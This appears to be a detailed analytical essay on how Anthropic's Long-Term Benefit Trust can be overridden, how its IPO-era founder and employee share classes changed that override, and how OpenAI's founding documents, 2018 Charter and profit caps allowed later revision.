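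Excluding non-voting stock matters because some of Anthropic's largest backers held no votes. Before he saw the charter, Stein-Perlman worried in an essay for AI Lab Watch that Amazon and Google might control a large fraction of the shares and easily reach a supermajority. It later became public that neither company held voting shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting Class N stock as mainly strategic business partners. Such investors can still put pressure on the company, for instance through the terms of their next investment, but their shares do not count towards an override.

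Stockholders can also transfer their votes by selling stock. From July 2024 the charter required Anthropic to give the Trust five days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock with half or more of the total voting power. AI Lab Watch suggests that 2% might have been a better threshold, but says it does not know what downsides the lower figure would have. A buyer who wanted enough votes for an override could apparently buy stock in smaller blocks without triggering the notice, and notice does not let the trustees forbid a sale.

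### The directors' vote

Changing the charter's Class T terms requires both stockholder votes and the approval of at least 75% of the board, which means four of five directors.

When the Trust could elect only one director, the other four could approve a charter amendment over that director's objection. From July 2024 the Trust could elect two, and the remaining three were too few to approve an amendment alone. On paper, the Trust's directors could therefore block an amendment some months before the Trust could elect a majority of the board.

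They could do so only if the Trust had filled its seats, and it was slow to fill them. It was due to elect its first director in the autumn of 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the election of Jay Kreps until May 2024. Critics complained in 2025 that the Trust had still not chosen a third director, almost a year after it became able to. While the Trust had elected only one director, the other four could still supply the 75%.

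Directors whom the Trust elects owe the same duties as the rest of the board, and they may support an amendment that the trustees oppose. But the trustees can remove them, so trustees who learned of such a proposal in time could replace any of them likely to vote for it. AI Lab Watch concludes that the board requirement would give the Trust a great deal of protection against charter amendments once it elected three of the five directors. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that stockholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent, because that consent matters a good deal if the trustees can dismiss directors whose votes an amendment needs.

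Anthropic's charter also gained a clause between 2023 and March 2025 that limits what a Trust-elected majority can do. For matters listed in a private Investors' Rights Agreement, the board may need the approval of either the director elected by the preferred stockholders or at least 61% of the serving directors. The Trust's three directors make up 60% of a five-member board, so they cannot decide those matters alone. Outsiders could not tell whether the list included a decision as important as dismissing the chief executive. Anthropic can evidently narrow the Trust's influence without removing its right to elect a majority.

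### Where the override is

Parts of the charter seem to protect Class T stock from the override that Anthropic described. On AI Lab Watch's reading, one provision keeps the stock in existence until the Trust decides to convert it, and another stops Anthropic from taking away the holder's powers while the stock exists. Together they would let the trustees veto any change, no matter how many stockholders wanted it. AI Lab Watch says this reading "seems crazy" and suspects a misunderstanding.

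Delaware law makes the reading more plausible. The class vote in section 242 would require the Trust's approval for an amendment ending its power to elect directors, even if the charter contained no special protection. If so, the Transfer Approval Threshold is an extra condition rather than an override within the charter. It would stop the trustees and a friendly board from rewriting the Class T terms with only an ordinary stockholder majority.

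Anthropic and the lawyers who designed the mechanism nevertheless say that stockholders can act without the trustees. The override is most likely in the Trust Agreement. The charter protects the Trust as the owner of the stock, but the agreement determines who makes decisions for the Trust. Stockholders who could amend the agreement could replace the trustees, or require them to convert the stock, and the Trust would then give the consent that the charter requires without the agreement of the trustees who opposed the change.

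The pseudonymous LessWrong author loops (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, which examines the charter as amended in September 2026. In that text, loops found no provision that lets other stockholders override the Trust. Converting Class T stock into ordinary common stock required the Trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes. From this, loops inferred that the means of dismantling the Trust must be in the Trust's own documents. This is indirect evidence about the 2023 charter, which Anthropic had since amended, but AI Lab Watch had found the same obstacle in the earlier text.

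The company and its lawyers have said that the override exists, and the charter states the thresholds. The claims that the override operates through the Trust Agreement and that this agreement uses the same percentages are inferences, though the lawyers' description of a "single, harmonized set of processes" supports the second well. There may also be other private limits. As loops points out, the charter implies that the Trust is a party to the Voting Agreement, which could commit the Trust to choosing directors in a certain way.

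For three years, outsiders could not check these inferences because Anthropic did not publish the Trust Agreement. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the exhibits to Anthropic's public-offering documents of 26 October 2026 included the trust and founder agreements. An agreement filed in 2026 may include later amendments, so it is imperfect evidence of what the 2023 version allowed.

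### Anthropic's reasons for the override

Anthropic called the Trust "an experiment" when it announced it, and said it was not yet ready to recommend the design to others. The company said the Trust had to withstand attempts to get around it when the stakes were high, but that people seldom get a new structure right on the first try, so it had designed an amendment process that "carefully balances durability with flexibility". It expected the trustees to agree to most changes, and said it had included the override because the Trust was experimental. The thresholds would rise, it said, because experience would reduce the need for changes and because more would depend on the Trust as AI advanced.

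These statements are strong evidence that Anthropic foresaw revision. Its description of how "most adjustments" would happen also suggests that it expected to make some changes with the trustees' agreement, even if it did not yet know which ones. The founders may therefore have intended to keep revising the design, as engineers expect to revise a prototype, without intending to weaken it.

The statements suggest only that the override was a precaution. A "failsafe" is something people install in case of trouble, and Anthropic presented the consensual routes as the normal ones. Neither the announcement nor the lawyers' account indicates that the founders planned to use the override, let alone abolish the Trust, though this is weak evidence that they had no such plan.

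Anthropic writes mainly about the possibility that the design is faulty, whereas its lawyers, Morley and colleagues, write about protecting stockholders from the trustees. Trustees with no financial stake would probably help to repair an obvious fault, so stockholders need to bypass them only if the trustees are the problem or do not agree that anything is wrong.

Stockholders might use the override to protect their interests even when the Trust is working as intended. Suppose the trustees elect directors who delay a profitable model because they think it is dangerous. Stockholders might regard that as a failure, even though Anthropic gave evaluating catastrophic risks as an example of what the Trust was for. Neither the published thresholds nor the explanations limit the override to fixing faults in the design. Whatever the founders hoped, an investor could reasonably have seen it as protection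 against trustees who pursued the Trust's purpose too far.

The schedule only partly fits the idea of an experiment. A year at the lower thresholds after the Trust became entitled to a board majority looks like a trial period. But the timing depended on how much money the company had raised, regardless of what the Trust did. When the thresholds rose in November 2025, the company had only about eighteen months' experience with a director the Trust had chosen. Fundraising reflects how much is at stake better than how much anyone has learned, so the schedule fits Anthropic's argument about rising stakes better than its argument about experience.

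### The dispute over whether the Trust is powerless

Before he obtained the charter, Stein-Perlman argued in an AI Lab Watch essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the Trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked. Stockholders might not need to use the override, because trustees who knew about it might avoid provoking them. He accepted, however, that others might need power over the Trust in case it collapsed or acted illegitimately, or simply to satisfy investors.

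Stein-Perlman objected mainly to the secrecy. Anthropic could have published a percentage instead of the word "supermajority", and he could think of hardly any reason to withhold it unless the details were embarrassing. When he read the charter, he found the thresholds fairly low until November 2025 but saw no major problem, and he called the absence of bad news a small positive update. After looking further into the company's shares, he tentatively called the threshold very reasonable, though he still could not establish who held the votes. In this case, the hidden terms were not as bad as the secrecy had suggested. That weakens the case for suspecting the Trust Agreement because it is secret, but it does not show that the agreement is sound.

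Stein-Perlman changed his mind more clearly about enforcement. Under the Trust Agreement, the company can enforce the Trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of its shares for long enough. He had feared this was a simple way to subvert the trustees. He later reported that an independent person had told him the clause was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. He had not verified this and remained somewhat suspicious.

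The reassuring explanation is consistent with the law on purpose trusts, which need someone to enforce them, although enforcing a trust's purpose is different from changing it. A minimum holding period may also deter investors from buying shares just to sue.

Enforcement could still favour financial interests over safety. The Trust's purpose includes a responsible balance between stockholders' financial interests and the public benefit. A stockholder could therefore accuse the trustees of neglecting the financial interests, and even a weak lawsuit takes time and money. The lawyers' account names two enforcers: the company, which the Trust is supposed to hold accountable, and the investors who profit from it. It mentions no comparable right for outsiders who think the trustees have neglected safety.

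Defenders of the Trust think the worry about stockholders is exaggerated. In a later online discussion, one commenter, who said they trusted Anthropic's current leadership, argued that nobody could remove the Trust's right to elect most of the board without the Trust's approval, except through "extremely difficult" amendments. The commenter added that earlier critics had badly misunderstood who held which kinds of shares.

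On the published thresholds, "extremely difficult" fairly describes an attempt that the founders oppose, at least from November 2025 and if they hold more than 15% of the votes. It is less convincing if the founders and the main investors agree, because they might then find the votes quickly, and the only remaining obstacle would be the board, or whatever the Trust Agreement requires. The defence therefore depends on the founders continuing to want a strong Trust, which is a weaker guarantee than a rule that would hold even if they changed their minds.

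Another participant accepted that the Trust had very strong legal power but doubted it had much influence in practice. He pointed to long delays in choosing directors and to trustees who did not treat the Trust as a full-time job. He also thought the trustees and the directors they had chosen lacked expertise in AI safety, and suggested that the Trust hire its own staff and receive reports directly from an Anthropic safety researcher. The defender replied that taking a few months to find the right person was reasonable, and that the Trust was meant as a backstop, not as day-to-day management. Raising the override threshold would not settle this disagreement, because it concerns how the trustees use the powers they already have.

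## How Anthropic changed the override before its 2026 public offering

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders and employees gained joint power to overrule the Trust when the company went public in November 2026. Under the 2023 rules, founders had shared that power with outside investors through the Transfer Approval Threshold. Anthropic mainly changed who could overrule the Trust, which kept its right to elect most of the board.

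### From a private charter to a public listing

Anthropic had already enlarged its board from five seats to seven. Since February 2026 the Trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors, as Zinner reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Under the charter as amended in September, common stockholders elected two directors, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, and the voting preferred investors elected one. loops found that the amended charter no longer required either the investors' director or 61% of the board to approve some decisions. Four of seven directors are only 57% of the board, so under the old rule the Trust's directors could not have made those decisions alone. The private Investors' Rights Agreement may still restrain them.

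However, the Trust was not using its full power. Jay Kreps, the first director it had elected, resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October. That left three Trust-elected directors and three others, and the chief executive could break most ties.

Anthropic filed confidentially for a public offering on 1 June. Fortune (2026) described a paper that rated its structure above OpenAI's, but noted that a supermajority of investors could end the Trust's power, which the magazine called a kill switch. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company was preparing stock with extra votes for its founders, who had never held such stock. According to *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026), Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company.

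On 17 September Anthropic combined the Trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one. The Trust held all of them, so this did not affect its power. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that by 25 September the company was asking stockholders to approve voting control for seven founders. The proposal followed the model of Palantir, a data-analysis company whose founders hold a similar special class of shares.

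Anthropic made its registration statement public on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The company scheduled the founders' new share for just before the offering closed. The September charter therefore contains the rules from before founder control, and a further amendment introduced the new ones.

### One share with 50.1% of the votes

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock. The public buys Class A, with one vote per share, while Amazon, Google and other business partners hold Class N, which has no vote unless the law requires one. The Trust holds the single Class T share. Employees other than the founders receive Class E, which votes only on limited matters. Founder LLC, whose members are seven of the founders, holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. Classes E, F and T carry no claim on profits.

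The founders' 50.1% of the vote also applies to the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. The founders can now fill all three seats without the other stockholders' support, so the preferred investors lost their reserved seat in the offering. Issuing more Class A stock does not dilute the founders' share of the vote.

Class F matters even more for amendments. All the Class A stock carries 49.9% of the vote, short of the majority that section 242 requires, so no ordinary amendment can pass if Founder LLC votes against it. If Founder LLC votes in favour, the amendment needs no other stockholder's support, unless the charter sets a higher threshold or the change entitles another class to a separate vote.

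The founders still cannot start the process without the board, and the Trust elects most of the board. On an ordinary amendment, such as a change to the company's stated public benefit, the founders and the Trust's directors can each block the other. Class F therefore gives the mission extra protection only as long as the founders want to protect it, because the 50.1% rule does not commit them to vote in the mission's favor.

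A majority of Founder LLC's members decides how to vote the share, so four people can control it, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If the founders cannot form a majority, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A holders split 60% to 40% on a proposal, the Class F votes split the same way and the proposal gets 60% overall, so the public stockholders have in effect decided the matter. Seven people who all vote yes or no will always produce a majority, so a deadlock requires an abstention or an even number of members.

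As founders leave the LLC, fewer people are needed to control it. With three members left, two could control it. The Class F share expires once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the LLC for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which carries a Reuters report on a draft of the prospectus, describes the count as covering co-founders "or their successors". If successors count, the share could far outlast the founders' careers.

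Founders lose their membership if they quit, die, sell too many shares or are removed for cause. But Lichtenberg reports that they can give away 98% of their stock and keep their say. The expiry rule thus depends much more on founders' connection with the company than on their financial stake in it.

Outsiders could not tell in 2023 who counted as a founder, but Anthropic names the seven in its prospectus. They do not include Benjamin Mann, although he has worked there since January 2021 and the company acknowledges that he is often called a co-founder.

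### What founders and employees can do together

Mowshowitz's ten takeaways from the prospectus include the joint power of founders and employees and a prediction that the Trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The list omits the voting threshold, which of the Trust's powers the two groups can overrule, and whether the trustees must ever consent. On the cover of the prospectus, Anthropic states only that Class E votes on "certain limited matters" and refers readers to "Description of Capital Stock" for the terms. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, calls these matters "specified protections".

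Employees have their own class of voting stock, Class E, and Mowshowitz reports that they can join the founders in overruling the Trust. They very probably do this through Class E, since no other class is reserved for them. These accounts don't establish the exact rule, and three details would greatly affect how strong the power is.

The size of the required employee vote would matter, because a bare majority of votes cast would be much easier to obtain than, say, three-quarters of all Class E stock. It would also matter whether employees voted in secret and whether former employees kept their votes.

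The meaning of "overrule" is also unclear. It could mean ending the Trust's right to elect directors, changing the agreement that governs the trustees, or reversing a particular choice of director. A power to end the arrangement would be like the override clause Anthropic described in 2023. A power to reverse individual choices would be more intrusive, since founders and employees could use it often while leaving the Trust formally intact.

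The word "overrule" suggests that the trustees need not consent. If so, the Trust's class vote on changes to its Class T powers is an obstacle to the new power, as it was to the 2023 override. The new power would have to operate through the Trust Agreement, or the charter would have to make the Class T powers end automatically when founders and employees vote to end them.

A week after the public filing, Anthropic changed when it would authorise Class E, the employees' class. It had first planned to do so "upon" completion of the offering. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 2 November, changed this to "immediately prior to" completion, the same timing as for Class F. This put the class in place before any public investor owned a share. The change may only have been a technical correction.

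Anthropic has also planned for a future without Class T. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report, quotes the prospectus's aim to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If someone who does not share Anthropic's mission obtained the Class T stock, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the public benefit. These arrangements show that Anthropic foresaw that the Trust's power could end, but not that it wants this to happen. Class T, unlike Class F, has no expiry rule.

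For now the trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They must give advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, so at least one founder will hear about a new trustee beforehand, though the notice requirement does not give the committee a veto. Zinner also mentions an approval requirement for one of the Trust's four board seats. If the Trust could not get that approval and left the seat empty, it would again lack a majority.

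### The old override and the new one

| | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | Stockholders with general votes, mainly founders and investors | Founders and employees, according to Mowshowitz |
| How high the bar is | From November 2025, separate votes of 75%, 50% and 75% in three groups, or 85% of all votes | A majority of Founder LLC, at first four of seven people, plus an employee vote of unestablished size |
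| Whether outside investors can use it | Yes, normally with the founders | Apparently not on their own |
| Whether it can lapse | No end date in the published terms | The founders' part should end with Class F |

An override probably now needs the agreement of fewer founders. The old group route required at least 75% of the founders' voting common stock. The seven founders own about 240 million Class A shares each, so if they had been the only founders under the old rule, with equal holdings, six would have had to agree. Now only four must agree. However, the old rule also required the consent of most of the investors, and the new one requires employees to agree, so whether an override is harder or easier overall depends on the employee vote.

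Investors may still be able to influence votes on the Trust indirectly. If the deadlock rule applies to those votes, Class A holders would decide how the founders' share is voted whenever the founders could not form a majority. They would also need the employees' support, but not the founders' agreement.

Anthropic had to rewrite at least part of the old formula because two of its three groups consisted of preferred stock, and the listed company's structure has only common stock. Private companies normally convert their preferred stock to common stock when they list, so a rule that counts Series A votes separately would no longer have any to count. Some revision in 2026 was therefore needed whatever the founders thought of the Trust.

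It does not explain why founders and employees took over the power. Anthropic could have kept the rule requiring 85% of all votes, which did not depend on preferred stock. Counting Class F, the founders would have had 50.1% of the votes, so an override would have needed another 34.9 percentage points from Class A's 49.9, or about 70% of that stock. Shares that did not vote would have counted against the change. Because many small investors never vote, the override would have been extremely hard to use, consistent with Anthropic's 2023 statement that changing the Trust should become harder over time.

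### Whether the trustees agreed

If the trustees agreed to the 2026 revision, the process worked as Anthropic had said it normally would. If stockholders made the change without their agreement, the company used its failsafe about three years after announcing the Trust, and critics who had called the trustees powerless would have a much better case.

Because the Trust could already elect most of the board, only two of the 2023 routes remained open: agreement between trustees and stockholders, or a supermajority of stockholders alone. Both require a stockholder vote, so the September request to stockholders does not show which one Anthropic took.

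Creating Class F may have required neither. The founders' share left the Trust with the same four seats, and the *Fox* decision suggests that diluting a class's votes does not by itself give that class a veto. Class T also had no general votes to dilute. The trustees' consent matters mainly for the new power to overrule them.

There are reasons to think the trustees consented. The board has to propose any charter amendment, and in September the Trust had chosen three of the six serving directors. loops reports that the chief executive could not break ties when he had a conflict of interest, and a proposal to give him and six colleagues control of the vote looks like an obvious conflict. The Trust's directors could therefore probably have blocked the plan. The trustees could also have filled the empty seat and replaced any of those directors who supported the plan against the trustees' wishes.

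The trustees seem more likely to have agreed to the change than to have had it forced on them, but this is still an inference from the rules. Wise, Ya Libnan and KSL mention no vote by the trustees, for or against, and the Trust has no duty to make public filings of its own, so the lack of a statement from it means little. Minutes or a signed amendment to the Trust Agreement would be much better evidence. Consent would also be less reassuring if the trustees gave it because they knew that founders and investors could act without them.

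### Protection from investors, or from the Trust

On a favourable reading, Anthropic was protecting its mission from stock-market pressure. The News International's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) describes the share structure as a way to safeguard the company's long-term safety mission. Anthropic warns investors that its governance may lead to decisions against their financial interests, and calls the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". On this view, the founders, who have worked together on AI safety for years, are less likely than public stockholders to dismantle the Trust for higher returns.

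The ownership figures support part of this. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund made up about 5% of the company, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in all. The founders' combined 1.7 billion would then be about 10%. Shares held by the fund, Amazon and Google don't vote, so the founders would have had around 15% of the ordinary votes, about the level needed to block an override by 85% of all votes. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stock. Without Class F, keeping that pledge could have reduced their combined share of the votes to about 3% and ended any veto they had.

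Special voting stock is also so common that adopting it is weak evidence of a company's attitude to its own safeguards. According to Lichtenberg, 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Most of those 15 had no trust that the stock could undermine. Founders would have reason to want Class F before a listing whether they valued the Trust or resented it.

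That argument justifies the founders' control over general votes much better than their power over the Trust. Class F by itself stops public stockholders from electing directors or passing amendments against the founders' wishes. Anthropic could have adopted it without letting anyone outside the Trust overrule the trustees. The power to overrule them needs its own justification. The obvious one is that trustees can also fail, so someone has to be able to correct them, and founders and employees arguably understand the mission better than investors do.

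Critics can reply that the Trust was supposed to hold these people accountable. The founders run the company, and the employees carry out its plans. When it announced the Trust, Anthropic wanted trustees to have no financial interest in the company so that they could weigh the public's interests independently. But at the offering price of $83, each founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion, and the fifth not pledged to charity was worth about $4 billion.

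Wise objects that public stockholders must trust the founders to be good stewards because they cannot vote them out. Ya Libnan gives the example of Meta, whose founder controls it through special stock. Meta spent years resisting stockholders who raised concerns about children's safety, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. Outside investors sometimes press for more caution, so insulating a company from them does not always help safety. Ya Libnan also notes that Anthropic spreads control among seven people, while Elon Musk alone controls SpaceX. But those seven left OpenAI together and may well agree on a decision that the trustees oppose.

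The employees are therefore the most important check in the new arrangement. Many joined for the mission and might refuse to help the founders weaken it, which gives the Trust a protection it lacked when investors held the other votes. But employees depend on the founders for their jobs, and those who own stock profit when the company grows. Requiring their consent helps most when the founders want something that the staff consider reckless, and much less when both groups believe that a cautious board is about to make the company lose its lead.

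In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita discusses what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit. By that standard, the change has mixed effects, because it takes the override from the investors with the clearest financial motive to use it but gives it to people who, though their motives are more varied, have the most to gain from being free of supervision.

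Neither reading shows what the drafters intended in 2023. They had called the Trust an experiment and expected to revise it, but they described an override held by stockholders generally, and no published statement from that time mentions a separate vote for employees or a controlling share for the founders. The reports of August and September 2026 link the new stock to the coming offering. This fits a response to the offering better than a plan made three years earlier, though the founders may have wanted such control for longer than they told investors.

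## What OpenAI's founding documents let its board change

OpenAI's founders wrote no override clause in 2015 because OpenAI began as a nonprofit, with no stockholders or trustees to override. A majority of its directors could therefore change almost anything in its documents. The attorneys general were the main outside parties who could object with legal effect.

### The certificate of incorporation

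OpenAI's incorporator, Jonathan Levy, filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's charity registry, includes copies of the certificate and the first bylaws. Under Article Three of the certificate, OpenAI exists for charitable or educational purposes, specifically to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. It is "not organized for the private gain of any person", and it "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

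The words "when applicable" left the founders free to publish less without amending anything. The purpose also leaves OpenAI's methods open. It mentions funding research but does not require OpenAI to do any, and the article also allows any lawful activity open to a nonprofit. Charities often own companies, so the directors could later set up a for-profit subsidiary without amending this text, as long as the subsidiary served the purpose.

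Article Five is much stricter. It dedicates OpenAI's property "irrevocably" to the purposes in Article Three and bars any private person from benefiting from its income or assets. If OpenAI dissolves, whatever remains must go to another tax-exempt charity or to a government. But the wording leaves open whether "the purposes in Article Three" means the purposes as Levy filed them or as the directors might later amend them. An attorney general could object if assets given for one purpose ended up serving another.

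No article of the certificate deals with amendment, so the default rule for nonprofits let a majority of the whole board change any article, including the purpose. The board used that power, and by 2025 the purpose was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed OpenAI's restructuring.

### The bylaws

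The bylaws, which took effect on 4 January 2016, make the directors OpenAI's only members, and a director who leaves the board stops being a member at once. Only the members can elect or remove directors, set their number (between one and seven) or amend the bylaws. The members also vote on dissolving OpenAI, selling substantially all its assets and amending the certificate, so the directors would have been approving their own proposals.

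This arrangement contradicts the certificate, under which OpenAI "shall not have any members". The certificate outranks the bylaws, so a court might have treated the membership as void. This would have made little practical difference, because the same people would have held the same powers as directors.

Only a few directors had to agree to change the bylaws or the certificate. On a full board of seven, four directors made a quorum and a majority of those present could act, so three could have changed the bylaws at a poorly attended meeting. Changing the certificate would have taken four, because the statute requires a majority of the whole board. Four could also have removed the other three without a meeting or any notice by acting in writing as members, which took only a majority, rather than as directors, which would have required unanimity. In August 2017 OpenAI listed three directors: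 Elon Musk, Sam Altman and one employee. Any two of them could have rewritten the bylaws or the certificate.

The directors seem to have amended the bylaws within a few years. The bylaws originally limited the board to seven directors, but OpenAI named eight in March 2019, so the board must have raised the limit by then unless it ignored its own rule.

Donors, researchers and the public had no vote. Musk gave money and advice, but he had a vote only because he sat on the board, which he left in February 2018. Days after the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman* described the board as having been "answerable only to itself" from the beginning.

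The founders also left out a safeguard they had discussed. In November 2015 Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. The bylaws of January 2016 have no such clause. The lawyers may have thought it redundant, because the board already controlled everything OpenAI did. The clause would have restrained the staff more than the directors, who could have repealed it by the same small vote as any other bylaw.

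### An ordinary power

OpenAI's board had the power to restructure under the default rule for nonprofit boards, and the bylaws added only that no outsider shared that power. Nobody had to draft a special clause for the board, as Anthropic's lawyers did for that company's stockholders.

The argument that revision was intended therefore loses one of its premises, that the drafters included a way out. Sincere founders would very often have left the same gap, so the certificate and bylaws show only that revision was possible.

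Critics can still point out that the drafters could easily have made change harder, by requiring a supermajority or giving an outside member a veto over changes to the purpose. Leaving these measures out suggests that the founders did not consider entrenchment urgent, or that they trusted themselves. The three directors knew each other well, so that trust may well have been sincere, but it would have looked much less adequate once billions of dollars were involved.

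### What the 2018 Charter announced

In April 2018 OpenAI published the OpenAI Charter, which is a statement of principles, not a corporate charter filed with a state. Clark (2018), testifying to Congress for OpenAI that month, said it "governs how we as an organization approach our mission". The Charter has no amendment clause, and a company normally needs no special vote to replace a statement of this kind.

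The OpenAI Charter is clearest about future change when it discusses openness. OpenAI was then publishing most of its research, but it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and make sharing safety and policy research more important. This does more than reserve a right to change, because it gives the direction of the change and the reason for it. Taken alone, the passage shows that OpenAI foresaw revision, and it would also show a plan if the founders had already decided to publish less.

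The Charter is vaguer about money. OpenAI anticipated "needing to marshal substantial resources" and promised to minimise conflicts of interest that could compromise broad benefit. A reader in 2018 could have taken this to mean that OpenAI would seek large donations. The Charter does not mention investors or promise that OpenAI will remain a nonprofit.

Other passages sound permanent. OpenAI wrote that its primary fiduciary duty, or duty to put another's interests first, was to humanity, and that the Charter would guide it throughout the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It also committed to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI wrote that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but left the specifics to case-by-case agreements.

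According to the blog post *Their principles*, OpenAI left this promise out of the principles it published in 2026 and committed to being transparent about when, how and why its principles change. The omission confirms that OpenAI could drop the promise, but because it came eight years later, it is weak evidence of what the authors expected in 2018.

### The adjustable terms of 2019

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a limited partnership, OpenAI LP, that could raise money from investors (OpenAI, 2019). The nonprofit was the general partner and controlled the business. Investors and employees were limited partners, who could receive profits up to a cap, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI was "hopeful" that the structure would last until it had completed its mission, but added that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". Of OpenAI's early texts, this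 comes closest to an amendment clause. It shows that OpenAI foresaw that it might revise the structure, though its hope that the structure would last is some evidence that it didn't plan to.

Several of the terms restrained the business more tightly than ordinary company law would have. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the partnership, and only directors without stakes could vote where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the Charter first, even if they lost their whole stake. As Not For Private Gain later pointed out, the for-profit arm's duty to put the mission above everything else came from its operating agreement. The law would not have imposed that duty, and the parties to an agreement can normally amend its terms. The duty could also weaken if OpenAI rewrote the Charter, unless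 the contracts tied investors to the 2018 text.

OpenAI put a warning in a large purple box at the start of this paperwork. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governs a later vehicle for stakes in the business, opens with a similar one. According to that warning, the mission and the Charter take precedence over any obligation to make a profit, the company "may never make a profit", and it may reinvest all its cash. Members cannot sell their interests or withdraw without the company's consent. Altman signed the agreement for the company's manager, which also signed for the members under a power of attorney, so the members did not sign individually. The signatures do not show whose consent the amendments needed.

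The warning protects the mission from investors who demand more than it allows, but does not stop the nonprofit from voluntarily offering them more, which investors would have no reason to refuse. The profit cap therefore depended on the nonprofit's directors, particularly those without a financial stake.

### How far the profit cap could move

OpenAI negotiated its profit cap with each investor in advance, so it never had a single cap. The well-known figure of 100 times the investment applied to the first round, in which an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds as the risk fell. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round and that later investors would have different caps. By 2021 Altman was describing the cap as "single digits now", apparently for new investors. *Info on OpenAI’s “profit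 cap”* concludes from this history that OpenAI tended to negotiate caps, a weaker description than "capped-profit company".

In November 2023 The Economist reported a rule change, which OpenAI had not publicly acknowledged, under which the cap of 100 would rise by 20% a year from 2025. Compounded, the cap would pass 200 after four increases and 600 after ten.

| Number of increases | Year, if the first came in 2025 | Cap, as a multiple of the investment | Most that a $10 million investment could return |
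|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2024 | 100 | $1.00 billion |
| 1 | 2025 | 120 | $1.20 billion |
| 4 | 2028 | 207 | $2.07 billion |
| 7 | 2031 | 358 | $3.58 billion |
| 10 | 2034 | 619 | $6.19 billion |

A rising cap can also take much longer to bind than a fixed one. Suppose that, without a cap, an investor would have been entitled to 25 times the investment when the increases began, and that this entitlement then grew by 30% a year. A fixed cap of 100 times the investment would start to bind in the sixth year, but the rising cap would not bind until the eighteenth. If the entitlement grew by 20% a year or less, the rising cap would never bind, and the nonprofit would never receive any excess from that investor.

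OpenAI may have had a respectable reason for the change. It had reserved the right to reinvest all its profits until it built AGI, so investors might have had to wait decades for a fixed sum that lost value each year. To an investor who discounts future money at 20% a year, the rising cap is worth the same whenever the payment comes. But the nonprofit would have borne the cost, and the public had heard only that caps would fall.

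OpenAI negotiated each cap, so the original terms show that it expected caps to vary, but not that anyone in 2019 planned to raise a cap already agreed. The people who later approved the increase may have been responding to investors' demands. OpenAI gave up capped returns in its 2025 recapitalisation, so most of the increases never took effect.

### What the founders wrote to each other

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many of the founders' messages public. OpenAI (2024) published a selection in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines messages released by the company with those in court documents. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists more emails and corporate documents that became public as trial exhibits. Both sides had reasons to release what helped them. Some passages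 are redacted, and the founders often moved discussions of structure to calls.

Only messages from 2015 and the first days of 2016 directly help explain the certificate and bylaws. Messages from 2017 and 2018 show what the founders expected when they wrote the Charter and began to design the capped-profit company.

| Founder | Publishing less | Adding a for-profit company |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Foreseen by June 2015 | No sign of a plan at the founding; planned by March 2018 |
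| Greg Brockman | Foreseen by March 2016 | Planned by July 2017, though in January 2018 he hoped to avoid it |
| Elon Musk | Agreed with Sutskever's plan in January 2016 | Preferred a company in November 2015; planned one in 2017 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Planned by January 2016 | Planned by July 2017 |

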